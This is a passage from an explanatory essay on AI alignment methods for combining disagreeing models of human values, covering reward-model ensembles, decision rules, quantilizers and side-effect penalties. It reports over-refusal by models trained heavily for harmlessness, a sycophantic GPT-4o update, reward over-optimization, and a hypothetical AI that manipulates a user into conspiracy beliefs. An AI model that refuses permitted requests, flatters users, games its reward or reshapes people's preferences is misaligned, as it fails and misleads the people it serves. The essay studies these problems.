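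Afrin and Shihab also tested five evaluators on mathematics problems, using 32 answers to each problem from a small model that was right only 3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Compared with using one evaluator, averaging all five substantially reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality and slightly improved the choices. Neither using the lowest of the five scores nor penalizing uncertainty clearly improved on the mean. With 120 test problems and so few correct answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

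These results fit a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). As an ensemble of n unbiased reward models grows, optimizing it approaches the best attainable result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them doesn't reduce it, and optimizing the ensemble approaches the best result according to their biased average instead.

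Scoring outputs with an outside reward model is a simple way to expose a shared bias. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares ways of training language models to be both helpful and harmless. When harmlessness had a high weight, the trained models refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them negative scores. Every training method in the comparison had the problem, so changing the method would not have revealed it.

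### When annotators disagree

This section has so far treated human judgments as the standard, with at most random noise in them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. After leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, it found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

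Few of these disagreements look like carelessness. Zhang and colleagues classified a sample by hand and estimate that more than 75% were influenced by factors such as the length or complexity of a reply, or an ambiguous request. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two replies were 356 and 53 words long, and a reasonable person could prefer either length. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One reply described such a server, and the other imitated its command prompt.

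Developers usually reduce such judgments to a majority vote before training a reward model. The resulting models score pairs that divide people much as they score pairs on which everybody agrees. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify the pairs that divided people. On their measure, where 0.5 is chance, ordinary reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every annotator's vote did not help. Reward models that predict a spread of opinion did better. One got 0.62 on the first dataset and predicted which reply people preferred as accurately as an ordinary model.

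These disagreements are between people, so they are not direct evidence that several models can fit one person, though even the person who typed the database request might not have decided which reading they meant. They do show that the reward models in an ensemble can agree when people don't. Suppose three of four annotators prefer the long answer about necklaces. Five reward models trained on the majority's choices may all confidently prefer it too. The variance of their scores then reflects how well the data determine the majority's preference, not how many people share it.

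### Missing data and different readings of the data

Much of the disagreement in the ensemble experiments comes from missing data. People had not compared enough unusual answers to determine how a reward model should score them, so the random seed decided. More comparisons should help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

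√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. When data are the limit, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the achievable gain by only about 9%.

Acceptable models can differ even when no data are missing. Suppose an annotator nearly always prefers the longer of two answers. In one model, the annotator likes detail. In another, the annotator wants accuracy but mistakes length for thoroughness, and might admit this. Both models predict the same choices, so collecting more choices of the same kind won't show which is right. An AI that optimizes for the first model will write at great length, and the result may score badly under the second.

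Training five reward models with different seeds doesn't produce this kind of disagreement. Reward models trained on comparisons usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward. This is Boltzmann rationality with only two options, so all five members interpret the annotator's mistakes in the same way, as random noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann on the second.

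In April 2025 this second gap appeared in a widely used product. According to Lambert, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that would endorse nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. One of the training rewards came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users preferred it in a comparison, although expert testers said something felt off. Ratings like these fit two models of what people want, one in which they want agreement and another in which they want good advice but also enjoy agreement. More ratings would probably not have helped OpenAI choose between the two.

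Acceptable models might diverge more under optimization than reward models with different seeds, because they can disagree about how to interpret every judgment, not just about the rare cases that nobody has judged. They might also diverge less, because an acceptable model has to treat people in a way they would endorse, which would rule out some of the stranger rewards, such as the one for refusing to discuss yogurt. A closer test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons with different assumptions about how annotators make mistakes, optimize a language model against each, and score each language model's outputs with the other reward model.

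## Ways of combining models that disagree

When acceptable models disagree about an option, an AI needs a rule for turning their ratings into a decision. Steiner imagines using ten models of your taste in food to predict the best possible meal. Nine of them rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten models also rate an ordinary meal 8.

The table compares the two meals under five rules. r(i) is model i's rating of an option, and d(i) is its rating of the default, which is what happens if the AI does nothing.

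| Rule | Formula | Strange meal | Ordinary meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ w(i) r(i), with weights w(i) that add up to 1 | 101.8 | 8 |
| Median | The middle rating | 2 | 8 |
| Worst case | The lowest r(i) | 2 | 8 |
| Average minus a penalty | Average − k × standard deviation, here with k = 1 | About −198 | 8 |
| Unanimity rule | Leave the default only if r(i) ≥ d(i) for every i | Blocked, if the ordinary meal is the default | Stays |

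Only the average favours the strange meal, and one model is enough to cause this. With equal weights, the strange meal wins whenever the tenth model rates it above 62. If the tenth model rates it at 1,000, giving that model a weight of about 0.6% is enough for the strange meal to win.

The median doesn't depend on how high the top rating is, which protects it from one wild overestimate, but it can also hide very low ratings from a minority of models. If six models rate a seafood dish 9, and four rate it −1,000 because they treat an old rash as a sign of an allergy, the median is 9 and the seafood ranks above the ordinary meal. The median and the average also depend on how many similar models are in the set. If nine slight variants of the tenth model are added, ten of the nineteen models rate the strange meal 1,000, and the median rises from 2 to 1,000. Steiner's thousands of models mostly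 overlap, so a designer would have to decide how to count near-copies.

Adding copies of a model doesn't change the worst-case rating, but a single pessimistic model can determine the result. A meal that nine models rate 100 and one rates 7 ranks below the ordinary meal. Steiner suggests, more generally, giving pessimistic ratings more weight than optimistic ones. For example, averaging the lowest five ratings would give this meal about 81.

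Subtracting a standard deviation penalizes unusually high ratings as well as unusually low ones. The strange meal's score of −198 is far below the lowest rating any model gives it. The rule can also reject a meal that every model prefers to the ordinary one. If nine models rate a meal 9 and the tenth rates it 100, the average is 18.1 and the standard deviation is 27.3, so the meal scores −9.2 and the rule chooses the ordinary meal. With ten models, a penalty of at most a third of a standard deviation avoids this. In the experiments with reward models, penalties of this kind sometimes reduced over-optimization but did not clearly beat the plain mean.

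The result of the unanimity rule depends on the default. If the default is the ordinary meal, the AI keeps it because nine models rate the strange meal worse. If somebody has already ordered the strange meal, the AI keeps that instead, because the tenth model rates switching to the ordinary meal as a loss of 992 points. If the default is going hungry, which all ten models rate 0, both meals pass and the rule doesn't choose between them.

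### Does caution make sense if one model is true?

Steiner's case for the cautious rules rests on a meta-preference that an AI not pick outcomes that one model of a person rates as wonderful if other reasonable models of that person give no clear answer. According to Steiner, this makes no sense for someone who believes in true values, and so thinks that one model is correct but doesn't know which. Such a person should update the models' probabilities on the evidence and average their ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If the tenth model has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, the strange meal offers a one-in-ten chance of something worth 1,000, and the believer would be wrong to turn it down.

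But believers have their own reason to distrust the strange meal, because the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, as in the example of Goodhart's curse. This is called the optimizer's curse, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and the highest of thirty averages about 2. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule before choosing, which lowers the high estimates.

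If every estimate is equally noisy and the options start with the same prior, this lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change which option wins. It can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on the same post describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first is correctly labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but these nine labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them, so the best guess for each of the nine is close to their average, 48.6. The box marked 50 is therefore the better choice, and the other nine in fact held 45 coins each.

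In the third post of his series, Steiner wrote that an AI that chooses the action with the highest predicted rating will predictably mess up because of the optimizer's curse. A reader objected in the comments that if all the predictions are equally noisy, that action is still the right choice, so overestimating it hardly matters. Steiner agreed, but added that unequal noise arises automatically when models fit curves to data, so correcting for the curse amounts to "telling you to stick close to the training data". *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments tested in experiments, also finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to pick the right option.

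We can apply this correction to the meals. Suppose a believer treats the ten ratings as noisy measurements of one true value, and expects meals in general to be worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The strange meal's average rating is 101.8, but the ratings are so spread out that this average has a standard error of about 100. The believer's estimate is then

5 + (101.8 − 5) × 2² / (2² + 100²) ≈ 5.04

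The models agree about the ordinary meal, so the believer leaves it close to 8 and chooses it. The believer is then as cautious as Steiner while still believing in true values.

This works because the believer no longer treats the models as rival hypotheses. If the tenth model is a hypothesis that may be exactly right, its rating of 1,000 contains no noise to correct, and the believer can discount the rating only by giving the model a probability below 0.6%. But when models fitted to limited data rate something very unusual, they seem more like a thermometer that is unreliable at high temperatures. If the tenth model is like that, the believer should mostly ignore its rating.

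So Steiner overstates the contrast, but there is still a difference, because the believer's correction raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones. Suppose nine models rate a dish 8 and the tenth rates it −1,000, while all ten rate a plain meal 4. With the same prior, the believer's estimate for the dish is about 4.96, so the believer would choose the dish, whereas the worst-case rule would choose the plain meal. A believer who worried that the dish was poisonous would need a different prior.

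An AI that thinks of a person's true values as a fact should also become less cautious as evidence accumulates. It has a reason to investigate until it is nearly certain and then optimize hard. Steiner has compared disagreement between models to uncertainty that an AI can't resolve. The two models of the reluctant addict that disagree about the value of the drug's pleasure might both still be acceptable once all the evidence is in. An AI that believes one of them must be true has to give each a probability that no observation will change, and then act on the average. Steiner would have the AI prefer options on which the two models agree.

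Even if no model of human values is true, caution isn't compulsory, and averaging the models is still permissible. The argument for caution depends on a meta-preference, that people would want an AI to be cautious with them. Somebody who would rather gamble on a single model could have the opposite meta-preference.

### Cautious rules in decision theory

Economists have studied both the worst-case rule and the unanimity rule, mostly for uncertainty about facts. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People generally don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on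 urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because if black has less than an even chance, red has more than an even chance.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a whole set of probability distributions, C, and value a bet f by its lowest expected utility:

value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

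Suppose the probabilities of black in C range from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility equals money. Then either bet on urn B is worth $30, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

They prove that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five conditions, most of them standard. The two less familiar ones are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion means that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives you an even chance of winning, whatever urn B contains, so the mixture is worth $50. Certainty-independence means that if you prefer one bet to another, you still prefer it after mixing both in the same way with the same sure prize.

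The urns pose a problem for Steiner's argument, because there is a truth about how many black balls urn B contains, and a cautious person still doesn't average. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended a worst-case rule for cases where a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". A strict Bayesian would reply that the cautious person ought to choose a prior anyway, and Steiner's claim that believers must average depends on that view.

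The theorem doesn't directly justify using the worst-case rule on models of a person either. It has many probability distributions but only one utility function, u, whereas Steiner's models disagree about utility. To use the theorem as it stands, an AI would have to treat "the third model is correct" as a possible fact about the world, which Steiner rejects. The worst-case rule for values is therefore an analogy with the worst-case rule for facts.

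The unanimity rule closely resembles one that the economist Truman Bewley describes in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011). His decision maker has a set of probability distributions and leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under all of them. The unanimity rule uses models of a person instead of probability distributions, and also permits changes that some models rate as no improvement. Suppose somebody holds a ticket for a bet on black from urn B, with the same set of probabilities as before, and you offer them $40 for it. Under the worst-case rule they would sell, because the ticket's lowest expected value is $30. They would keep it under Bewley's rule, since the ticket is worth $70 if the probability of black is 0.7. If they had started with $40 and no ticket, they would have refused to buy one at that price under either rule.

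### A defence of averaging

Armstrong has defended averaging, despite proving a theorem with Mindermann that does much to undermine the idea that true values can be recovered. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong supposes that an AI knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. Some may add value roughly in proportion to their size. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything to have value. Still others, including suffering, may be disastrous if they go negative.

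Averaging over all the possibilities can already produce quite cautious behavior. If one in ten of the candidate necessities is real, letting a single candidate fall below zero reduces expected utility by about a tenth. If only one in a trillion trillion is real, the AI can accept the risk in return for a large enough benefit elsewhere. The worst-case rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it treats every candidate as if it were real.

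Armstrong also shows that the worst-case rule can sacrifice almost any amount of value once something is going badly. Suppose nine models rate a person's diet 8 and the tenth rates it −5. The worst-case rule would accept a new diet that the nine models rate −4.9 for a one-in-a-million chance of raising the tenth model's rating to −4.

Armstrong argues that designers need some reason to expect a cautious rule to work better. If they have one, they can ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then build the answer into the average. They could include Steiner's meta-preference this way, as a loss of utility whenever the models disagree. Armstrong admits that the same effort could also produce a better set of functions for the worst-case rule, and the two approaches then start to look alike. The dispute is therefore largely about whether designers can write down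 the right trade-offs. Armstrong allows that they may not be able to, in which case the worst-case rule might be safer in practice.

Abram Demski doubts that averaging solves the problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he points out that if a slightly wrong utility function is unsafe to optimize, averaging several doesn't fix this, because a weighted mixture of them is also slightly wrong. The mixture may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization, but that isn't guaranteed. In the discussion that followed, Armstrong agreed that the mixture has to include the correct utility function. He proposed defining a person's values as the output of a procedure for constructing them, so that the correct function is in the set by definition, provided the set is enormous. This makes averaging safer only if people would accept what the procedure produces. The cautious rules have a similar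 weakness, because they can't protect anything that every model leaves out.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a different problem for averaging. A driver has to cross ground where an enemy has laid a known number of landmines, some of them duds, and every route crosses places where there might be a mine. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows the enemy wants the car to hit a live one. The driver should therefore plan for the worst arrangement of mines, because the enemy will have chosen it. This supports the worst-case rule for adversarial Goodhart, as with the snack manufacturer. It is less clear that the rule applies to an AI that simply searches for high ratings, since that kind of search favours options the models disagree about without aiming for the worst outcome.

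### Putting models on one scale

All of this assumes that a rating of 8 means the same thing in every model. But each model's units and zero point are arbitrary, as a reward function's are, so the tenth model's 1,000 may reflect only its units.

If we divide all the tenth model's ratings by 100, it rates the strange meal 10 and the ordinary meal 0.08. The ratio between the two ratings is unchanged, but the averages across all the models are now 2.8 for the strange meal and 7.2 for the ordinary one, so averaging now favors the ordinary meal. Adding a constant to one model's ratings doesn't change which option has the highest average, since every option gains equally, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If we subtract 1,000 from all the tenth model's original ratings, it rates the strange meal 0 and the ordinary meal −992, so the worst-case rule now favors the strange meal.

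A natural solution is to stretch every model's ratings so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The strange meal then averages 0.1 and the ordinary meal 0.9. But with this method, the result depends on which other options are included. Suppose we add a poisonous meal that nine models rate −1,000 and the tenth rates 0. The nine models' rescaled ratings become about 0.994 for the strange meal and 1 for the ordinary one, while the tenth model's are 1 and 0.008. The strange meal now averages 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.90, so adding a meal that every model rates worst has changed which of the other two ranks higher.

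Sometimes the models cover different kinds of things. For example, one may describe a person's liking for whole activities, such as dancing, and another their liking for brief sensations, such as the taste of sugar. An AI has to translate one model into the other's terms before it can compare these preferences.

The unanimity rule doesn't need a common scale. It compares each model's rating of a change only with the same model's rating of the default, and changing a model's units or zero point can't reverse that comparison. But the rule can't account for the size of gains and losses. If nine models rate a change as an enormous improvement and the tenth rates it as slightly worse, the AI has to leave things as they are.

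### When the person changes

A person's preferences at different times can also disagree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does to them. The paper assumes the AI knows exactly what the person would want in each state of mind, so any remaining difficulty isn't due to ignorance.

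In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to. Showing them scores −100 the first time, when the original Bob judges it, and +100 each time after that. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead.

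Using only the person's initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will hate being a poet once he is one. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Making the AI look only one step ahead doesn't reliably help, because clickbait can succeed immediately and only later make people lose trust in the AI's recommendations.

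Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an AI. Seven of them can leave the person worse off, according to at least one version of the person, than if the AI had done nothing. The eighth avoids this by requiring that a policy π satisfy

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every θ

where θ is any state of mind the person could reach, and EU(θ, π) is the total reward expected from π as judged in that state. They call this unambiguous desirability. It is the unanimity rule with versions of a person in place of models and with inaction as the default. If several policies pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

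However, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. It is for Bob, since any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse by his original preferences. Unlike the earlier world of happiness and beauty, Bob's example has no unused resources that would let the AI help one version of him without harming another. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

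They also point out that a different story could fit the same numbers and make the influence seem desirable. The AI might be offering music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. The rule would block the lessons too, because the mathematics doesn't specify which changes in a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's preferences cover such changes directly, which would add something like Steiner's meta-preferences. Bob might then say that his conspiracy-theorist self shouldn't count. Leaving out a version of a person can only make the unanimity rule more permissive, but somebody still has to decide which versions to leave out. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled this.

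### One model for many people

Developers often combine preferences without deliberately choosing a rule, by fitting one reward model to many people's pooled comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. They measure how well an AI that serves this user serves the real ones by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the AI achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

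In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and is Boltzmann-rational when choosing between two answers, with a larger β meaning more consistent choices. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is true however many users there are. For β = 5, the limit is about 2.5.

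The proof uses the fact that the probability of choosing an answer levels off as the preference for it gets stronger. Suppose β = 5 and 4.8% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The minority's strong preference for a is then balanced by the majority's weak preference against it, so every answer wins half of its comparisons and the data don't distinguish a from the others. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.048, while every other answer has about 0.019.

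Standard training with human feedback can do much worse than this limit, especially with a KL penalty. Suppose 2.5% of users value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c. With β = 5, b beats c 3.1% of the time and a beats c 3.0% of the time, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never writes c, and the penalty stops it from learning to, training will push it towards b, even though a's average utility is about eight times b's. The worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

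Gölz and colleagues prove that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always matches the lower limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy the KL limit allows, rather than fitting one reward function. For β = 5, this guarantees users at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

The result suggests that an AI shouldn't pool the judgments of several acceptable models before working out what each one values. However, it doesn't favour cautious rules over averaging, because Gölz and colleagues take the highest average as the goal. It also depends on their putting every user's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1 and giving everyone the same β. Choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in utility, so if some users are more consistent than others, assuming the same β makes the more consistent users'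 preferences look stronger.

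## Ways of staying where the models agree

An AI with a cautious rule for combining ratings may still search through every option it can think of, including strange ones that no model rates reliably. Designers can also limit the search so that the AI rarely reaches those options. Most such methods start from something people already trust, such as their usual behaviour, and let the AI depart from it only slightly or only after asking.

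### Quantilizers

If one model of your taste rates a strange meal 1,000 and nine others rate it 2, an AI that maximizes the first model's rating will serve that meal every night. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It needs a score, U, and a base distribution, D, of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the dinners you would cook for yourself. It ranks these actions by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

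Suppose you would cook the strange meal once in 10,000 dinners. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the best-rated 1% of your usual dinners, so it serves the strange meal about once in 100 nights. If you would never cook it, the quantilizer won't either.

In general, the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, written Q(a), is at most D(a)/q. Let C(a) be the harm that a does according to some other model, where C(a) is never below zero. Then

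E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) C(a) = E_D[C]/q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI drew actions from D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives this limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

C can be the harm according to any acceptable model, so this bound doesn't need a true utility function. It holds for all acceptable models at once, including ones nobody has written down, but it is useful only if people's usual behaviour does little harm according to each of them. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets a higher expected score without making some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in D.

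An AI designed only to reach a good enough score might do so by building a second AI that maximizes the score. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing its decisions to a maximizer would be very unlikely under its base distribution.

### When the bound is worth having

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits an action's real performance into the score U and a hidden part that the designers left out. Suppose the hidden part is never a benefit, and in people's own actions it costs k on average. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

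E_Q[U] − k/q

Suppose people's actions score 10 on average, the best tenth average 30, the best hundredth average 45, and k is 1. Imitating people guarantees 9, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 20, and one with q = 0.01 guarantees only −55. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of k to choose q. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

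The guarantee can fail if the hidden part is sometimes a benefit. Suppose 19 of every 20 plans people make do one unit of hidden harm, and the other does 19 units of hidden good. The hidden effects average zero, so k is 0, but a quantilizer that ranks the beneficial plan low will do harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks are like this, because an AI's actions could have enormous good and bad effects much later.

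Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, but the real goal was to hop far and for a long time. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but performed poorly on the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

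The bound also weakens quickly if the AI quantilizes again at every step. Over ten independent steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten wrong choices in a row, each of which people make one time in ten. People would cause the disaster about once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer could cause it every time if its score favours the wrong choice at each step. Quantilizing once over whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but the AI can then do no better than the best tenth of people's complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps by treating the unknown harm as a penalty that adds up from step to step, and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy. That assumption doesn't fit the example, where there is no harm until all ten wrong choices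 have been made.

Steiner thinks quantilizers avoid adversarial options, which score well only because they exploit a flaw in the score. Quantilizers stay within the familiar range and don't search for the flaws that remain there. But Steiner thinks they optimize too weakly for problems that people find hard, since a random pick from even the top 1% of actions isn't much of an improvement. This seems right, because the inequality that limits harm also limits success. If one in a billion of the plans people might try would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Reducing q to one in a billion could find the cure every time, but the bound on expected harm would then be a billion times the base level.

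### Asking for help

A quantilizer also needs the base distribution, but designers usually have only a learned imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limits on divergence from a starting policy become unreliable when that policy is a learned imitation, because the imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take. In theory, a base policy that asks for help when it is uncertain avoids this problem.

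Asking can also be the only way to avoid a permanent mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent with two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which on its own. It can't learn by trial and error because a wrong choice can't be undone, but it can ask a mentor who knows the answer.

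In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give such an agent a set of world-models that predict the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It can also let the mentor act instead, and always does so if every plan has a worst case of zero. Otherwise, it is more likely to defer the more reward it thinks the mentor might gain over its own cautious plan.

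In the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also improve on the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which always gives twice the reward of the other, the agent will come to favour the better one.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's models are complex enough to represent, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

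(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c × w is the prior probability of a variant in which everything is the same until E happens and all rewards are zero afterwards. Nothing that happens before E can count against this variant. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. People don't have to define E or even know that it would be bad.

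The required caution can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that w can become much larger in practice if the mentor makes all the decisions at first. But the agent requires too much computation to be practical unless its set of models is very simple, and it avoids unprecedented events that people would welcome as strongly as it avoids harmful ones.

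*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that uses no rewards and instead copies a demonstrator, using many models of how that person behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, which is zero if the models agree completely, it asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The AI turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

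In one simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits on noticing that the recommendations don't fit. The AI started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps it asked about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the AI asked in about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide.

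Cohen and colleagues prove that asking becomes rarer over time, and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the AI acts, as long as the true demonstrator model stays among the leading ones. But their proven limits are far looser than the simulation's results. One theorem caps the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With the simulation's settings and all models equally likely at the start, the cap is about 2 × 10^50.

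Other results make clear how much depends on the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that asks less and less often, for mentors whose way of acting an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to an agent that also has to earn rewards and never sees exactly the same situation twice. It needs a measure of how similar two situations are, so that it can apply what it has learned to similar situations and ask about unfamiliar ones. If that measure has n dimensions, the bound on how far the agent falls behind its mentor in T steps grows roughly as

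T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

To make the guaranteed average shortfall ten times smaller, the agent needs about 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10^22 times as many if n is 10.

Cohen and Hutter assume that one of the agent's world-models is exactly true, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that one of its models of the demonstrator is. Their proofs that the agent eventually almost stops asking for help depend on these assumptions, because evidence gradually brings the leading models into line with the true one. Someone who denies that a person has one true set of values can still accept a true model of the demonstrator, since there can be a fact about how a person would act even if there is none about what they want overall. But models that agree about behaviour can disagree about values. An AI that perfectly imitated the reluctant addict would buy heroin on 29 days out of 30 and have no reason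 to ask. If it asked whenever acceptable models of the addict's values disagreed, it might never stop asking, because even unlimited evidence might not bring those models into agreement.

### Limits on side effects

Designers can also penalize an AI for changing the world too much. One way to do this is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner developed. The AI has a main reward, R, and a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be things that anybody wants. It estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after taking action a, Q_i(a), and after doing nothing, Q_i(nothing). It then looks for the action with the highest value of

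R(a) − λ Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

where λ controls how heavily it penalizes change. Suppose a robot has to clear an attic, and its auxiliary goals are to read the old letters there, sell the furniture and turn the room into a bedroom.

| Action | Main reward | Letters | Furniture | Bedroom | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sort the boxes | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
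| Burn everything | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

With λ = 0.5, sorting scores 5.5 and burning scores 3.5, so the robot sorts the boxes. If λ is below 0.3 it burns everything, and if λ is above about 2.3 it does nothing. The method penalizes improvements as well as other changes, so sorting loses points for making the attic easier to turn into a bedroom, whereas the unanimity rule has no such penalty.

The formula gives a modest guarantee. The robot acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, so the total change can't exceed the gain in main reward divided by λ. If an acceptable model of the owner's values is one of the auxiliary goals, this limits how much the robot can lose according to that model. But Q_i measures what the robot could achieve, not what the owner will get. For example, a robot that locked the owner out of the attic might still be able to read the letters itself.

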